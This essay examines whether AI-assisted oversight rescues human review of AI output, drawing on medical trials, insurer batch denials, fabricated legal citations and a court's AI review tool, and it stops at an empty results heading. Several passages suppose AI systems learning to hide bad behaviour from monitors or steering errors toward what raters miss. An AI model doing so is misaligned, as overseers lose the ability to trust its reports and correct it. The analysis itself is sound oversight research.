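# Does AI-assisted oversight make the evidence from professional review too pessimistic?

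## The argument from professional review and the objection to it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. In most workplaces, the system drafts a diagnosis, a contract, a benefits decision or a piece of software, and a qualified person reads the draft, corrects it if necessary, and approves it. Professional sign-off is approval by someone who is also accountable for the work.

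Legislators rely heavily on human oversight of algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey last revised in late 2022, collected 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, so the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate and let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability". He would prefer that agencies first show the public evidence that an algorithm belongs in a decision at all and that the proposed human check works. Policy has not moved far in that direction. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector rules.

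Much of the trouble comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It causes errors of omission, where the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. Over-reliance is a narrower term and easier to measure. It means that a person accepts a wrong AI suggestion on an item they would have judged correctly alone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names no other psychological bias, and they doubt that awareness will do much when the tool's design and the working conditions help to cause the bias.

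### The inference

From this record some writers draw a conclusion about much more powerful systems. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Professionals who check machine output have training, legal duties and often personal liability, and they still miss many of the machine's errors when time is short.
2. The overseers of advanced AI will face more output than these professionals do.
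3. That output will also be harder to judge.
4. Nothing about the future overseers' situation will make up for the difference.
5. So human oversight of advanced AI will fail.

This is a good argument from the easier case to the harder one, because professionals look like the best case available. The liability in step 1 needs a qualification, though. A liability sink is a person who bears the legal blame for errors they had little real chance to catch, and bearing that blame doesn't make them able to catch those errors.

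Support for step 2 comes from Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must review whatever people send them. Naito starts from a simple condition. If $V$ is the number of items that need review in a period, $L$ the reviewer time that one item takes, and $C$ the reviewer time available, then real review is possible only while

$$V \times L \le C.$$

Once the product exceeds $C$, reviewers either leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly. The number of incoming items can rise quickly. Naito cites the example of the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

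The source for step 3 is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), in which Shi, Christ and colleagues build tests of how well people and models judge AI behaviour. They describe outputs that grow longer, more complex and "more strategically optimised", with the human at the end of the chain "fast becoming the weak link".

Step 4 is easy to leave unstated, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

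### The objection

AI-assisted oversight is human supervision of an AI system in which other AI tools help find, rank or explain possible faults. People who must approve an AI's work today usually have only the AI that did the work. Future overseers could also have several others whose only task is to look for faults in it. If people will supervise advanced systems this way, a record of unaided sign-off is rather weak evidence of how well they will do.

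Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed this position most fully, under the name "amplified oversight". Their *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a demanding target. A human should be able to give feedback on an AI's output as good as if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

The paper illustrates the idea with a contract of several thousand pages, written by an AI. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. If a second AI, trained to point out flaws in contracts, picked out a few lines, a lawyer would only have to judge whether those lines are a flaw. The AI would do the time-consuming search, and the lawyer would still judge what the client intended. The paper compares this with the distinction in computer science between problems that are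 easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

The objection is strong because the progress that makes AI output longer and subtler can also improve the AI critic that helps people review it. A model capable of writing a contract too difficult for human readers to check should also be able to criticise one. If so, steps 2 and 3 of the inference are much weaker.

The professional record may also measure something narrower than oversight. Green limits "human oversight" to judgment at the moment of a specific decision. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, draw on a taxonomy in which a human who must approve every output is a gate in the process, whereas an overseer stands outside the process and can correct what it produces. Routine approval provides no oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on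 AI*, define oversight as an activity that "may be technologically supported", and they include the people who watch a system's behaviour over weeks and retrain or redesign it. A radiologist who corrects one report is doing a small part of that. So oversight could in principle be decent even when sign-off is poor, provided that somebody does the rest of the work.

### The tools and the shortages they address

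A reviewer may lack time, attention, knowledge or access to the facts that would reveal a fault, and no single tool supplies all of these.

Confidence-based routing saves time because an organisation accepts the AI's judgment where its confidence is high and sends only the other items to people, who can then spend longer on each. The confidence score often comes from resampling, which means asking a model the same question several times and treating agreement among its answers as a sign of reliability. In one version that Shi and colleagues use, the model answers a fixed number of times, and its confidence is the share of answers in the largest matching group, so eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. The obvious weakness of this method is that a model gets a perfect score if it makes the same mistake all ten times.

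A monitor is an AI system that reads another system's actions or reasoning and blocks them or raises an alert. It can provide constant attention, reading everything to the same standard all night. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an arrangement for catching misuse that keeps costs down by having a small model read every request and pass a small share of uncertain ones to a larger model.

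An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output for a human judge. It mainly supplies knowledge, because it can explain why a line of code or a clause is wrong to a judge who would not have noticed. In the contract example, it also saves a great deal of time. If the judge cannot tell whether the criticism is sound, another AI can criticise the critic. Debate extends this by having two copies of a model attack each other's answers before the judge.

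The remaining tools give supervisors access to the model. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation instead of only its outputs. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the answer it has just given is correct. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its faults before others do. It reveals behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary cases, and it happens before deployment, when nobody is waiting for the reviewer to sign off. A control protocol is a set of safeguards designed to hold even if the supervised model works against its supervisors.

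Many of these tools are meant to achieve complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. This depends on the two making different mistakes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that systems combining human and machine work better among several flawed assumptions about oversight. Such systems can work worse when the human slows the machine down and the machine's inflexibility gets in the way of human judgment. In an early measurement, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. There was little to gain, since the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items.

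### Whether the tools inherit the weakness

Critics of the objection can accept all of these tools and still ask who checks them. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise this problem for police forces that adopt general-purpose language models. An older police tool might produce a risk score, and an officer could add context it lacked without checking how it worked. A language model that summarises intelligence does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out again, and a reviewer who does that gains nothing from the model.

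They argue that the obvious aids do not help. The same process produces a model's output and its explanation of that output, so the explanation can be wrong in the same ways while sounding just as reasonable. Interpretability is still experimental, and a force that rents access to a commercial model cannot inspect its internals.

The contract example partly answers this. A lawyer who receives a suspect clause can judge it without redrafting the contract, so finding an error doesn't always mean redoing the work. But this holds only for flaws the critic found. To be sure that the critic missed nothing, the lawyer would have to read the several thousand pages, so the dilemma still applies in full to that task. The point about internals applies to customers, but much less to the companies that trained the models and hold their weights. Relins and Birks's preprint makes a conceptual argument and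 does not measure how much any tool helps.

Naito goes at the same question from the side of quantity. To the suggestion that AI can verify AI, the reply is that a verifier which is itself fallible needs verification, and that as long as a person is accountable, the chain ends with a human whose time is limited. Better tools do raise what that human can get through. The question is how much this buys. Suppose the load $V \times L$ grows at a compound rate $g$ per year, while capacity grows in a straight line at a yearly rate $a$ and starts out $s$ times as large as the load. Then the load overtakes capacity after $t^*$ years, where

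$$t^* = \frac{\ln s + \ln(1 + a t^*)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

The time before the load exceeds capacity depends on the starting advantage $s$ only through its logarithm. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4 years.

That second figure is useful for thinking about routing and monitoring. A system that settles 95% of items and hands a constant 5% to people has made that cut, assuming the items it hands over take no longer than average. The gain is large but temporary. The result can be escaped altogether only if the share that reaches people keeps falling every year or human capacity also compounds. If capacity grows at a compound rate $h$, the load overtakes it only when $g$ is greater than $h$. Supporters of amplified oversight can argue that AI critics are capacity that compounds, and Naito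 can reply that the last human in the chain is not. Which of them is right depends on how much of the final judgment the human has to make, which can't be determined from the formula.

Naito calls the framework uncalibrated and limits it to fields where mistakes are grave, no mechanical test of correctness exists, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone may submit. This excludes a hospital with a fixed caseload and output that a machine can formally verify. An AI developer fits awkwardly, because it decides how many agents to run and could run fewer. One further claim does apply in most settings, namely that when a tool removes the common errors, the remaining ones become rare, and people are disproportionately bad at spotting rare things.

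### The arithmetic of two checks

How much a second check adds comes down to one multiplication:

errors that pass both checks = the first check's miss rate × the second check's miss rate *on what the first check missed*.

Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of faults and a human reviewer misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 5% of faults get past both. If the human misses 95% of the faults that the AI missed, 9.5% get past both, which is half a percentage point less than with the AI alone. The table shows the results for 1,000 faulty documents.

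| Out of 1,000 faulty documents | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses | 100 | 100 |
| The human, tested alone, misses | 500 | 500 |
| The human misses, among the AI's 100 misses | 50 | 95 |
| Faults that pass both checks | 50 (5%) | 95 (9.5%) |

The second row can mislead because the human, tested alone, catches half of all faults in both columns. Testing the human and the AI separately therefore cannot distinguish the two situations. In the right-hand column, the human does well on faults that the AI would catch anyway. Shared errors are mistakes that two checkers make on the same items, so the second check adds less than its own accuracy suggests. The multiplication is also valid only if somebody acts on each fault the AI catches, and it leaves out the time that false alarms take.

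A human reviewer and an AI can miss the same faults for two reasons. Some faults are hard for both to find. The human may also rely on the AI and assume that a document has no faults because the AI flagged none.

Data from Shi and colleagues indicate the size of both. They put 3,957 safety-related questions to Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, which answered 65.3% correctly, and to committees of three unaided raters, who answered 62.5% correctly. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%, even without AI help. Other committees saw three candidate answers, with reasons, generated by Sonnet. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it, which raises the share of all questions that both got wrong to between 27% and 28%. This comparison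 is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the drop. But the drop is what one would expect from over-reliance, and it occurred even though the designers had hidden the model's confidence and shuffled its answers to discourage deference.

Layered checks can still help, because a second check is useful if it catches any of the errors the first one missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends combining several methods of detecting misuse because their failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but adds that research on combining some of these techniques had not quantified the benefit. Adding a second AI instead of a person does not by itself solve the problem of shared errors. In tests by Shi and colleagues, two models shared more of their errors than a model and a human committee did.

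### A record that may be too kind

The record of professional review might also mislead in the opposite direction, by making human oversight look better than it will be. The systems that doctors and lawyers check today are weaker than the ones the argument is about, and they are not trying to get anything past the reviewer. For example, an image classifier's chance of missing a tumour does not depend on whether the radiologist is tired.

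*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, raises a version of this worry about experiments on oversight. These experiments have to imitate a future in which the AI is more capable than its judge, usually by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge. According to the paper, the real gap between AI and judge will probably also include reasoning ability and persuasiveness, which hiding a text from a clever judge doesn't reproduce. The paper makes this point about debate experiments, but the point applies at least as strongly to professional review, because nobody designed that record to imitate the gap.

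A system's errors can drift towards the places where people do not look even if the system has no hostile intentions. Developers train models partly on human approval. If raters approve answers that look good but are wrong, training will produce more of them, and the remaining errors will be ones that raters tend to miss. In the two-check formula, this raises the human's miss rate on the errors that remain. A system that worked against its supervisors would raise it faster.

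This reply strengthens the conclusion that unaided people will not manage, but it also weakens the evidence for the tools, because researchers tested them on today's systems too. For now, it is an argument about what might happen, with no estimate of how large the effect would be.

### Five questions for each case

Unlike slogans about "humans in the loop", five questions separate the possibilities above, and their answers can differ within the same case.

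1. Does the help beat unaided review?
2. Does the team of human and AI beat the AI alone?
3. What happens where the AI is wrong?
4. Does the gain survive real workloads?
5. Could the supervised system adapt to the check?

The usual headline result is that people do better with AI help than without it. This can be true even if the human contributes nothing, because anyone who defers to a better judge improves. Comparing the team with the AI alone shows whether the human adds anything, and the results tend to be less encouraging. Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT, an AI critic for computer code, did better than individual humans, but the team of human and critic did not do better than the critic alone. Gaube and colleagues treat this kind of synergy, where the team outperforms the AI, as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above detecting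 errors or taking over when the system fails. An organisation might reasonably settle for less if it needs a person in place for legal reasons or rare emergencies, but it should then not count that person as a second check.

Averages can hide the answer to the third question. Shi and colleagues tried a second form of assistance, in which Google's Gemini broke each task into parts and proposed answers to most of them. The committees' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. That trade might be acceptable for ordinary office work, but it is close to the worst available for oversight, because an overseer is there to catch the AI's errors.

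The fourth question is how an experiment differs from a job. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. Even with this light workload, the tutors complained of repetition and doubted that their corrections changed anything. Better interface design made the work somewhat more stimulating but did not remove their doubt. Eight tutors are too few to support a general conclusion, but a one-hour laboratory session could not have shown the problem.

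As for the fifth, most professional settings give the system no opportunity to adapt, so a favourable result there does not settle the question. The danger is clearest when a developer uses a monitor's alerts in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* advises caution about this, because a system penalised whenever the monitor flags its behaviour may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The monitor would report fewer problems in either case, and the overseers could not tell from its reports alone which had happened.

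## Doctors, insurers and lawyers approving machine output

The best-controlled evidence on professional sign-off comes from medicine, because researchers can plant errors in an AI's output and count the errors that doctors catch. The evidence from insurance and law comes from real cases, where the stakes are higher but nobody controlled the conditions.

### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors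 in three of the six cases. The other half received unaltered recommendations.

Three graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

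These averages understate the harm in the faulty cases because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, the raw gap in those cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice. Some physicians in the error-free group may have scored well only because ChatGPT's advice prevented a mistake they would have made alone. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap comes from over-reliance in the strict sense, where physicians follow bad advice but would have been right on their own.

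In *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of these on average. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four, and only one doctor fixed them all.

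Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in, so they were clearly reading at least part of it. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

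This simulation also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the doctors would have missed the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Both studies used far more errors than a good tool would produce, which could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors might make a reviewer suspicious, and rare ones are harder to stay alert for.

Evidence from working hospitals is less alarming, though it mainly measures how often staff use AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts offered to them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in real pilots, where almost every draft needed editing. A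 doctor who ignores most drafts can't pass on many of their errors, but these figures don't show how many errors remained in the drafts that doctors did use.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real consultations, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is fairly good evidence that doctors did not copy the tool's output wholesale. The trial does not show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment, because it did not deliberately introduce any.

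### A second opinion from other models

A later study by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple form of AI-assisted oversight. The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

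This supports the objection, because physicians did better when other models flagged which advice to doubt, and the help required no extra effort from them. The size of the gain is uncertain, and the physicians received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The planted errors are a bigger limitation. The researchers chose them, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a language model errs in ordinary use, other models may be prone to the same error, so cross-checking could help less. A trial that used ChatGPT's own mistakes would test the objection better, though it would be less convenient to run.

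### Denials in batches

Many US states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna's PXDX system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of conditions for which the company will pay for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director to sign.

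Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, including 121,000 by one director, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The total comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna met Naito's condition that the load stay within its doctors' capacity only by cutting the time per claim to about a second.

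Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not prevent anyone from getting care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

PXDX is a matching list, much simpler than a language model, and the reporting gives no error rate for its denials. It describes one disputed claim, for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether the patient had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so appeals would reveal few of the system's mistakes.

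The Cigna case is weak evidence of how well people can judge a machine's output, because a doctor who never sees the file has nothing to compare that output with. It is much stronger evidence of how little work an organisation may be willing to accept as review.

### False citations that survived an AI check

Lawyers in the United States support their arguments with quotations from earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent both the quotations and the decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks court filings with such invented material, had recorded 709 cases worldwide by 24 December 2025, including 482 in the United States, according to Mondaq's *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners to Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations*. In a few of these cases, the lawyer had used a second AI tool to check the text.

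In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment case before the California Court of Appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer told the court that he had written first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run the result through other AI platforms to check for errors. He admitted that he did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were false. Most of the cases existed, but some did not concern the point at issue, and a few were made up.

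The opinion does not report what output the other platforms gave the lawyer. James Mixon, managing attorney at the same court, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the tools "amplified each other's fabrications". That may be right, but the opinion doesn't establish it. The platforms might have missed the false quotations, added some of their own, or given warnings that the lawyer did not act on.

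The opposing lawyers also missed the false citations, though they had good reason to look for weaknesses in the brief. They seem to have learned of the problem only when the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself. The judges and their staff found the fabrications when they tried to look up the cases.

In *Gauthier v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.*, a federal case in Texas, the plaintiff's lawyer submitted a filing that cited two nonexistent cases and contained several invented quotations, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Texas Lawbook reports that he had drafted it with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He told the court in November 2024 that he had checked the content with Lexis AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, and that it "failed to flag the issues". Goodyear's lawyers pointed out the false citations in their reply, but he did not correct them until the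 court demanded an explanation.

Both lawyers used an AI check instead of reading their sources. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about lawyers who read the sources and also use an AI check. They also cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because when an AI tool catches a false citation, the lawyer deletes it and no judge hears of it. They do show that a professional can run an AI check and still file a brief in which almost every quotation is false.

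### A chatbot's opinion and a database lookup

If a lawyer asks a second chatbot without access to a legal database whether a citation is genuine, it can only judge whether the citation resembles real ones. Invented citations pass that test easily, because the first chatbot produced them by imitating real ones. A database search compares the citation with a list of actual decisions. The search can fail, for example if the list is incomplete, but its failures have little to do with how convincing the citation looks. This makes it much closer to an independent check than the second chatbot is.

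A search of this kind catches only some faults, however, as three examples from *Noland* show.

| Fault | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, apparently an invention | A search for the citation |
| The case exists but does not contain the quotation | A passage on repeated motions, attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin* | A search of the decision's text |
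| The case does not support the argument | *Peake v. Underwood*, cited on repeated motions, which it does not address | A reading of the decision |

Most of the cases cited in the *Noland* brief were real, so checking only that the cited cases existed would have missed most of the false quotations. Software could have caught them without any judgment by searching for each quotation in the decision it supposedly came from. The last row is harder to check because, although an AI tool given the full decision could point to the relevant passage, the lawyer would still have to decide whether it supports the argument.

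A correct warning helps only if someone handles it properly. In the *Iovino Declaration*, a lawyer told a court how wrong citations had stayed in a brief after a database check. Claude had given two real cases the wrong reference numbers, and a Lexis add-in for Microsoft Office reported that it could not find them. The lawyer searched for the cases by name, found both, and left the wrong numbers in place. The add-in did not flag a third citation, which pointed to an earlier opinion in the right case, because that opinion existed.

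### Why the reviewers failed

Several causes are at work in these examples, and AI tools could remove some of them more easily than others.

Lack of time is the obvious reason reviewers miss errors. A doctor cannot assess a claim in 1.2 seconds, and court staff who review a debt case in about four minutes have little time to question it. In principle, AI can help a great deal by settling easy items or pointing to the sentence most likely to be wrong. But lack of time doesn't explain every error. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. Neither that trial nor Biro's simulation varied the time available, so they can't show how much a longer review would have helped.

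Trust in fluent text is another likely cause. A confident, well-written paragraph may look like the work of someone who knows the subject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies that had tested the idea directly. A warning from another model can interrupt this trust, as the ratings in the 2026 trial may have done. But if the warning is also a fluent paragraph, the reviewer may trust it for the same bad reason, a problem that a failed database search avoids because it contains no prose.

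Some reviewers may not know enough to recognise an error. A doctor who has not followed changes in COVID-19 vaccination guidance will not notice that a recommendation is outdated. AI tools are well suited to supplying the missing fact when it is on record somewhere, but less so when it is not. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender, which no critic could have recovered from the claim alone. Relying on tools may also make this problem worse over time, because specialists who use image-reading AI may lose some of their own skill. Missing knowledge explains little of what happened in *Noland* or *Gauthier*, since both lawyers were able to read a court decision.

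The hardest cause to remove is an employer who rewards speed. Every month Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review of every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. An AI tool that summarised each patient's file would answer part of his objection by making proper review cheaper, but it could not make the company want the results of that review. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, it expected to reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. A tool that found good reasons to pay some of those claims would reduce the saving.

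Employers also decide how to use the time AI saves. If an AI critic halves the time a careful review takes, a manager can let reviewers examine each item more closely or give them twice as many items. Researchers who test the tool on a fixed number of items will not observe that choice.

### The signer's liability

An organisation can create a liability sink by requiring an employee to sign off on a machine's output before it takes effect. The signature satisfies the rule that a person must decide. If something goes wrong, the signer takes the blame, even though someone else chose the machine and set the workload. Green criticises the same arrangement, complaining that oversight policies let agencies shirk accountability.

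The lawyers in *Noland* and *Gauthier* bore the blame, but they were not liability sinks, because they could have caught the errors by reading the cases they cited. If the former employees' account is accurate, Cigna's doctors had much less chance to catch a wrong denial. But ProPublica reports no penalty for any of these doctors. The cost of a wrong denial fell first on the patient, who received the bill, and The Hospitalist reports that the patients who went to court sued the company.

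Little in the sanctions decisions suggests that an AI check reduces the signer's responsibility. In *Noland*, the Court of Appeal ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and it sent a copy to the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers. The judges called the amount "conservative" and were lenient because he had not meant to deceive anyone and had expressed remorse. They did not list his use of other AI platforms to check the briefs as a reason for leniency. The court held that lawyers cannot delegate citation checking to AI or any other technology. It also rejected his excuse that he had not known AI could fabricate sources, since the press and the courts had discussed the problem for years.

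In *Gauthier*, Judge Marcia Crone ordered the lawyer to pay $2,000 and take a one-hour course on generative AI. He also had to give his client a copy of the opinion (HR Daily Advisor). The payment was well below the $7,521.26 that Goodyear said it had spent dealing with the filing. The judge criticised him for filing without reading the cases or even confirming that they existed, and for failing to respond when Goodyear raised the problem (quoted in eDiscovery Today, 2024). Published accounts of the ruling mention his admission and apology, but do not mention the judge giving him credit for having used Lexis AI.

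The lawyer's response once the error is discovered seems to matter more. The law firm Jenner & Block concludes in *California Courts Send Clear Message* that lawyers who admit AI errors at once face manageable consequences, while those who deny or minimise them face investigations and heavier sanctions.

Courts also hold people responsible for text they did not help write. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* describes a case in which one lawyer drafted motions with false citations and two others signed them without reviewing them. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each. A federal order of July 2025, *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation USA*, quotes earlier rulings that a signer must read the authorities in a filing and that good faith does not excuse failing to do so.

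This rule is reasonable for a brief with 23 quotations, which a lawyer can check in an afternoon, but would be much less reasonable for someone who had to approve 121,000 items in two months. That person would have the same responsibility but not enough time to meet it, and an AI check that doesn't count legally would not protect them.

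## Court staff reviewing debt cases with an AI assistant

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, also have more cases to approve than they have time to read. In thousands of these cases, the plaintiff requests a default judgment, which a court can grant against a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit. The plaintiff is often a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from the original lenders and tries to collect them. If it wins, it may be able to take part of the debtor's wages.

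*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which a Stanford University team tested the Default Assistant, an AI tool it had built for this work. The experiment tests the objection fairly directly because it compares aided with unaided reviewers and also measures the tool on its own, which the medical trials of faulty advice did not do.

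### The workload and the audit

The court's research attorneys, staff lawyers who examine filings for the judges, receive as many as 30,000 default judgment requests in debt cases each year. The researchers estimated from the number of weekly requests and the staff hours available that attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In that time, an attorney must check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

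The law requires more than a quick look. Since 2014, debt buyers have had to support their claims with certain documents and a sworn declaration, according to California Courts. If they have not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Staff cannot rely on defendants to point out what is missing, since only 6% respond.

To find out how many defects got through, law students working as research assistants examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case. Three of them judged every case independently, and the majority decided. They found that the court should have refused the judgment outright in 4% of cases, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late or left out essential evidence. In another 10%, it should have reduced the amount. A further 32%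 contained technical errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before getting a judgment.

Some of the audited cases came from a random sample of requests, whether or not the court had granted them. Six of these had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had refused none of the sample on the grounds the audit covered. The researchers estimate that the court may enter over a thousand erroneous judgments a year. This figure is rough because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 2% to 8%.

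The Los Angeles court is probably not unusually careless. Stanford Law School's Rhode Center, which helped develop the tool, regards the court as a national leader for having staff check these requests at all. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota which suggests that courts may not thoroughly examine the documents that the law requires.

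### How the assistant checks a file

The Default Assistant covers seven requirements and splits them into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the debtor's last payment. It handles each file in five steps.

1. Text-recognition software converts the scanned documents into text and stores them page by page in a searchable database.
2. For each question, a search retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant.
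3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables needed to answer the question.
4. Ordinary software looks for each extract in the original file, replaces it with an exact copy, and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The language model uses the surviving extracts to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.

The reviewer sees the recommendation next to the quotations and can open the original page with the passage highlighted. A case that fails any of the smaller questions fails the whole requirement.

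A mechanical check like step 4 would have exposed the false quotations in the *Noland* brief, but it can't establish that the model chose the right passage. If the search in step 2 overlooks a page that contradicts the plaintiff's claim, the recommendation may be wrong even if every quotation the reviewer sees is genuine. The researchers found that such search failures were rare in the 20 cases they used for development.

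The design follows *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation improves decisions if it helps a person verify the AI's answer. An account of the model's reasoning may only make the answer more convincing. Confirming a highlighted payment date takes a few seconds, while finding it in 55 pages may take several minutes. The experiment did not test this design choice because no group saw the recommendations without the citations.

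### Results with 66 law students

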